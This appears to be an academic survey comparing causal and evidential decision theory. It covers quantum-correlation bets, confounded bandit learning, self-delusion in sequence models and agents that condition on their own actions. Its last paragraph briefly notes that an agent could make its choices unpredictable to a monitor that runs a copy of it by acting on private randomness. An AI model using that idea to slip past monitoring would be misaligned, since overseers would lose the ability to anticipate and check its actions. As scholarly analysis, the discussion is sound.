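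Cavalcanti argues that CDT fails even if Alice gives superdeterminism only a tiny probability ε. Her causal expectation of F is then at most 2ε + 2.83(1 − ε), which is below the quantum value, and the host can set the winning threshold between that bound and the quantum value. But this does not show that she should decline to play. If one hypothesis is true of all the boxes, F will be about 2 with probability ε and about 2.83 otherwise, so her causal probability of winning is 1 − ε. At the stated prizes, she should play unless ε is above 0.999. To make CDT and EDT disagree when ε is small, the host needs to change the prizes, not the threshold. If ε is 1%, the game is worth $990,000 under CDT, so Alice should prefer a certain $995,000, while under EDT she should still play.

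Ahmed and Caulton (2014) reach a similar conclusion with other bets in *Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations*. They find that CDT conflicts with EDT and with the observed statistics under three of eight hypotheses about the experiment, and that giving any of the three a nonzero probability creates a problem for CDT. They concede that no conflict arises under the many-worlds interpretation.

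### Lawful correlations without causes

Koberinski and colleagues reply that CDT can take account of a correlation even if it has no causal explanation. CDT agents should match their probabilities to the objective chances, and quantum mechanics supplies those chances under any interpretation. CDT and EDT then recommend the same bets. On this view, Ahmed and Caulton impose conditions that supporters of acausal correlation already reject, such as the condition that the chance of one result does not depend on the other.

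Schwarz similarly objects that Ahmed gives CDT the assumptions that Bell refuted. Ahmed answers that the chances might satisfy those assumptions in each single case but vary between cases, and so differ from long-run frequencies. But Koberinski and colleagues point out that Bell's proof already allows for such variation, as long as the settings are independent of it.

This is a good defence of CDT if the correlations are acausal. It also explains why two-boxers need not treat Newcomb's correlation the same way, since the disposition screens off that correlation. The defence is weaker against superdeterminism, where the choice of settings is evidence about a common cause. Someone who takes that hypothesis seriously and accepts CDT must say, as two-boxers do, that the winners were lucky in what the boxes held.

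The experiments also pose a problem for the causal Markov condition, from which the rules of do-calculus follow. Changing the setting on one side does not change how often each result occurs on the other, so the exogeneity axiom still holds for the distant result taken alone. But the two results remain correlated after we take account of every ordinary common cause. Stern describes two responses. The first, Daniel Hausman's, restricts the Markov condition so that it does not apply to quantum correlations. An agent then cannot use a graph to work out how the results are jointly distributed and has to get those probabilities from physics.

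Paul Näger instead suggests keeping the Markov condition and giving up faithfulness, the assumption that variables are independent only when the graph d-separates them. The graph can then include an influence from one side to the other that doesn't change the distant frequencies because its effects cancel exactly. If a setting influences the distant result in this way, that result counts as an effect of the setting, and CDT recommends playing.

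## Agents that learn from records of actions

In Cavalcanti's game, Alice could not tell from other players' winnings how the boxes worked. Agents that estimate consequences from data often face a more ordinary version of this problem. Records of past acts give P(y|a), where y is the outcome, but CDT requires P(y|do(a)). The two differ when whatever led people to choose an act also influenced the outcome, as with the kidney stone treatments. An agent can estimate P(y|do(a)) by choosing acts at random.

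*Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, by Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), gives the example of doctors who prescribe an expensive drug mainly to wealthy patients, who eat well and would recover without it. Poorer patients rarely get the drug and tend to react badly to it. Suppose, for illustration, that half the patients are wealthy, and that doctors give the drug to 80% of them and 20% of the others.

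| Recovery rate | With the drug | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Wealthy patients | 90% | 90% |
| Poorer patients | 40% | 50% |
| All patients, in the doctors' records | 80% | 58% |
| All patients, in a randomised trial | 65% | 70% |

The drug helps nobody, but in the records it seems to raise the recovery rate by 22 percentage points. If the records don't include wealth, nobody can correct this error by adjustment. A trial avoids the problem because a coin toss, not the patient's wealth, determines who gets the drug. *Best Arm Identification with Unknown Post-Action Context Distribution* (2026) relies on the same fact. In the causal version of its problem, a learner chooses among interventions that affect the reward only through an intermediate variable. The learner's own trials give usable estimates even where observational data would mislead.

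### Using the intended act as evidence

A drawback of randomising is that it ignores what each person was about to do. Bareinboim and colleagues show how much this can matter in a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payouts. Their main example is a casino with two slot machines.

Without realising it, gamblers choose a machine according to whether they are drunk and whether a machine is blinking. Each is the case half the time, independently of the other. The casino has worked this out, and its machines pay least to the gamblers they attract:

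| Situation | Machine the gambler prefers | Machine 1 pays out | Machine 2 pays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, not blinking | 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober, blinking | 2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk, not blinking | 2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk, blinking | 1 | 20% | 40% |

Gamblers who follow their preference win 15% of the time on either machine. State inspectors, who send people to machines at random, find that both pay out 30% of the time, the legal minimum. Neither result favors one machine over the other. But gamblers about to play machine 1 must be in the first or last row, where machine 1 pays out 15% of the time on average and machine 2 pays out 45%. For those about to play machine 2, the figures are reversed. Everyone should therefore play the machine they were not going to play.

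The general rule is to choose the act a that maximises

E(Y|do(a), the agent was about to choose x)

where Y is the payout. The agent conditions on the intention x, which is evidence about the hidden factors, and compares interventions on the act. In the split graph that Richardson and Robins use, this means conditioning on the natural choice while varying the imposed one.

With two machines, the records and the inspectors' trial together supply the missing number. Half of the people the inspectors sent to machine 1 were going there anyway, and they win 15% of the time. Since the overall rate is 30%, the other half must win 45% of the time:

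0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.45

With more options, this calculation is not generally possible without the causal graph. Bareinboim and colleagues instead propose interrupting agents just before they act, recording what they intended to do, and randomising their actions separately within each group that had the same intention.

They tested the rule in simulations of 1,000 plays, each repeated 1,000 times. Every player used Thompson sampling, a standard method that chooses each option with the probability that it is the best, given the evidence so far. Compared with someone who knew the hidden factors, a player who ignored intentions lost about 150 payouts, no better than guessing. A player who took intentions into account lost 11, and one who also started with the casino's records lost about 1. In a second casino, machine 1 looked better in the records (40% against 15%), but machine 2 looked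 better in randomised trials (37.5% against 35%). The same three players lost 84, 13 and 5 payouts there, respectively. In both casinos, taking intentions into account reduced losses much more than adding the records did.

The intention plays much the same role as the "tickle" in the tickle defence, so in Newcomb's problem the rule recommends taking both boxes. In the casino, knowing the intention changes the best act because the hidden factors determine which machine is better. The rule also works only if intentions remain connected with those factors. A gambler who had learned to switch might start out intending to play the better machine and then switch to the worse one.

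Skalnes (2022), in *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward*, proves that, under certain graphical conditions, the best policy that uses intentions is no better than the best one that ignores them. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the rule to problems with many successive decisions. In these problems, the system can ask a human for the intention, and a planning method limits how often it has to ask.

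A later paper, *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016), points out that learners may have no access to the intentions the rule requires, and proposes using data on whether people follow the recommendations they receive. For example, a patient who takes a treatment only when a doctor prescribes it differs from one who would take it anyway, and this difference partly reveals the hidden factors. *Thompson Sampling for Noncompliant Bandits* (2018) covers cases in which the learner cannot see whether people complied. The learner then intervenes on the recommendation, which may not determine the act.

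### Sequences of acts

An agent that makes several decisions has to settle which of its own acts count as evidence. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, consider an agent that alternates between acting and observing. A hidden state c may influence both its actions and its observations. Let h be the history so far, a the next action and e the next observation. They find two ways to extend EDT and one way to extend CDT:

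- Action-evidential: P(e|h, a) = Σ_c P(c|h, a) × P(e|h, a, c)
- Policy-evidential: P(e|h, policy) = Σ_c P(c|h, policy) × P(e|h, policy, c)
- Causal: P(e|h, do(a)) = Σ_c P(c|h) × P(e|h, a, c)

The first agent updates its beliefs about the hidden state on the action it is about to take. The second updates on that action and all the later ones it plans to take. The third, which follows CDT, updates on neither. Each agent values an action by adding the utility of the next observation to the value of continuing from there, then averaging over possible observations using its own probabilities. CDT has only one version because interventions on later actions provide no evidence about the next observation.

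The two forms of EDT lead to different choices in an example about a parasite that makes people want to pet cats. Half the population has the parasite, which lowers utility by 10 units unless a doctor removes it, and the removal lowers utility by 4. A healthy person who skips the doctor always meets a kitten, and an infected person meets one 20% of the time. Petting the kitten adds 1 unit, and 80% of infected people pet it, compared with 20% of healthy people. Both evidential agents would refuse to pet the kitten, because petting it would be evidence of infection.

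| Agent | Value of skipping the doctor | Value of seeing the doctor | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-evidential | −4.3 | −4 | See the doctor |
| Policy-evidential | −3.5 | −4 | Skip the doctor |
| Causal | −4.4 | −4 | See the doctor |

Before it has met a kitten, the policy-evidential agent treats its plan not to pet one as evidence that it is healthy. This result depends on a detail of the model. The policy-evidential formula conditions on the actions along the path that actually occurs, and people who meet no kitten still make a second, meaningless choice, which matches the plan half the time. If that choice always matched the plan, the plan would no longer be evidence of health, and this agent would see the doctor too.

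The causal agent also values binding commitments more than the evidential agents do. Before the prediction in Newcomb's problem, it would pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. Both evidential agents would refuse the contract because they expect to take one box anyway.

Everitt and colleagues also show that the causal agent's behaviour depends on a modelling choice that cannot be determined from the data. For any model with several hidden states, there is a model with only one that gives the same probabilities for the agent's actions and observations. The evidential agents behave identically in both models, but in the single-state model the causal agent behaves like the action-evidential one, because it has no uncertainty about the hidden state. An agent that learns only the probabilities of actions and observations therefore has no basis for computing P(e|h,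 do(a)).

### Sequence models and self-delusion

A sequence model, such as a language model, predicts the next item in a sequence from the earlier ones. A model trained on records of an expert's actions and observations can act by doing what it predicts the expert would do next. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain in *Shaking the foundations* why this can fail when the expert knew something the model does not.

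In an example from Ortega and colleagues, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knew where the prize was and always opened the right box, so P(prize|a) is 1 for both boxes. The model has no information about the prize's location and picks each box half the time. If it then conditions on its own choice, it assigns probability 1 to having found the prize, whichever box it picked. The correct probability is P(prize|do(a)) = 0.5. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion.

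The error can survive feedback. If c is the hidden fact and o is what the agent observes after acting, the two ways of updating are, up to a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1,

P(c|a, o) ∝ P(c) × P(a|c) × P(o|a, c)

P(c|do(a), o) ∝ P(c) × P(o|a, c)

Conditioning on the model's own act includes the factor P(a|c), as if the expert had performed the act. Ortega and colleagues give an example with five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the conditioning model plays machine 3 and loses. The loss divides the odds that machine 3, rather than any particular rival, is the best by three, but having chosen it multiplies those odds by six, so they double overall. In three runs of 20 rounds shown in the paper, the conditioning model ended up mostly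 playing the wrong machine twice, while the intervening model found the best machine every time.

For a language model in a conversation, the user's words are observations and its own words are actions. People who write that a restaurant serves tacos have usually seen the menu. A model that guesses "tacos" and then conditions on its own sentence treats the guess as if it came from someone who had probably seen the menu.

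Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy called counterfactual teaching. During training, the model performs its own action, and the expert then reveals what they would have done at that point. The training score depends on how well the model predicted the expert, but the sequence continues from the model's action. The model learns to predict the expert without treating its own past acts as evidence. This requires an expert who can respond to the model's mistakes, because recorded demonstrations no longer apply once the model does something the expert did not do. Ortega and colleagues leave open how to learn from recordings alone, but they expect the problem to be small where observations reveal most of what the expert knew.

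Their treatment of past actions differs from that of Everitt and colleagues, whose causal formula treats only the next action as an intervention and uses P(c|h) to count every earlier action in the history as evidence. Which treatment is right depends on what produced the earlier actions. Someone who has just taken both boxes in Newcomb's problem should bet against finding the million, as Stalnaker recommended, because the choice came from the disposition that the predictor examined. The model's choice between the prize and the frog did not come from the expert's knowledge, so it is not evidence of what the expert knew.

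### Agents that predict their own actions

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) design agents to condition on their own acts. Each agent assigns probabilities to "universes", which specify both how the agent behaves and how everything else responds. It updates these probabilities on its actions as well as its observations, then chooses an action using the action-evidential formula.

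They give two reasons for using conditioning. It makes forms of cooperation possible that CDT rules out, and it fits current foundation models, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily represent interventions. A defender of CDT can accept both reasons and still deny that conditioning is the right way to choose, because the first is an appeal to results, of the kind one-boxers make, and the second concerns what is easy to build.

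The cooperation occurs in a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two agents that care only about the current round. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that agent gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each agent initially assigns probability α to the other being an exact copy of itself, and otherwise assumes the other's policy was drawn independently from the same pool. Cooperating gains 1 point against a copy, because the copy cooperates too, and loses 1 point against an independent agent. Cooperating is therefore better when the probability of facing a copy exceeds one half.

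If α is below one half, both agents begin by defecting. But each round in which they make the same choice is further evidence that they are copies. Let m be the probability that a policy drawn from the pool would have defected in every round so far against an opponent that did the same. The agents start cooperating, and never stop, once

α > m/(1 + m)

With α = 0.2, this happens when m falls below 0.25. If the pool contains enough committed defectors to keep m from falling that far, the agents defect forever. Meulemans and colleagues argue that α should be large, because a universe with two identical agents takes roughly half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity.

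Conditioning leads to cooperation here because the agents' acts come from the same program. In the prize and frog examples, the model and the expert choose in different ways, so conditioning leads to delusion. An agent can learn which situation it is in if its hypotheses include the true universe, with the agent as part of it. Meulemans and colleagues prove that its predictions then converge to the truth. Over many rounds of the prize problem, such an agent would learn that its own choices find the prize only half the time.

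The convergence covers only what actually happens. Agents that always cooperate never see what would have happened if they had defected. Each may believe that the other cooperates only when it cooperates itself, and mutual cooperation will never contradict this belief, even if the other would have cooperated regardless. Mutual cooperation therefore does not show whether the agents were right to condition on their acts. Agents whose beliefs do not link their acts in this way defect, as in ordinary game theory.

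### When an agent's acts supply interventional data

Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, take the opposite view and treat an agent's acts as interventions if they meet a condition called Intervention Independence. When an agent sets a variable X to the value x, its control signal must determine that value independently of X's usual causes and of the random noise in X. They prove that the outcomes then follow P(y|do(x)), because the action replaces the equation for X and leaves all the others in place. They conclude that language-model agents produce valid interventional data when they call software services, run code or write to databases, provided this condition holds. They note that it fails when the action passes through the process the agent is reasoning about, as when the agent rephrases a prompt to the same model.

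They use this result to argue that rewards for correct outcomes are not enough to teach causal structure. If a hidden cause produces both X and Y, a learner that sees only their association cannot tell whether X causes Y, but one that sets X itself will find that Y does not respond. The first point holds only while X follows the hidden cause, since an ordinary bandit learner that chose X by coin toss would also find no association.

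The condition is too weak if read literally. Suppose a language-model agent can restart a company's servers, which normally restart on a fixed weekly schedule, and it picks the ones whose error messages look worst. Its choice is independent of the schedule, the usual cause of restarts, but depends on the faults behind the messages, which also affect whether a server recovers. The agent's logs could make restarting look harmful even if it helps every server. For the theorem to hold, the control signal must also be independent of the outcome's other causes, as it would be if the agent picked servers at random.

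Deployed agents rarely act at random, because to be useful they must respond to what they read. We can still learn the effects of their acts from the logs if the logs include everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome. Given the error messages, the choice of server may carry no further information about the fault, and Rule 2 then lets us treat the observed choice as an intervention. If the logs omit the messages, a model later trained on those logs is like Ortega and colleagues' model, which imitates an expert without access to the information behind the expert's choices.

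Logging the prompt does not help an agent choose an act when the outcome depends on other copies of the same model, or on a monitor that predicts the agent by running a copy. The shared weights are then a common cause of the act and the outcome. The agent cannot make its choice independent of the weights by reasoning harder, but it could by acting on a random number that the copies and the monitor do not have. For a player in Newcomb's problem, asking whether Intervention Independence holds is the same as asking the familiar question of whether the choice is an intervention.
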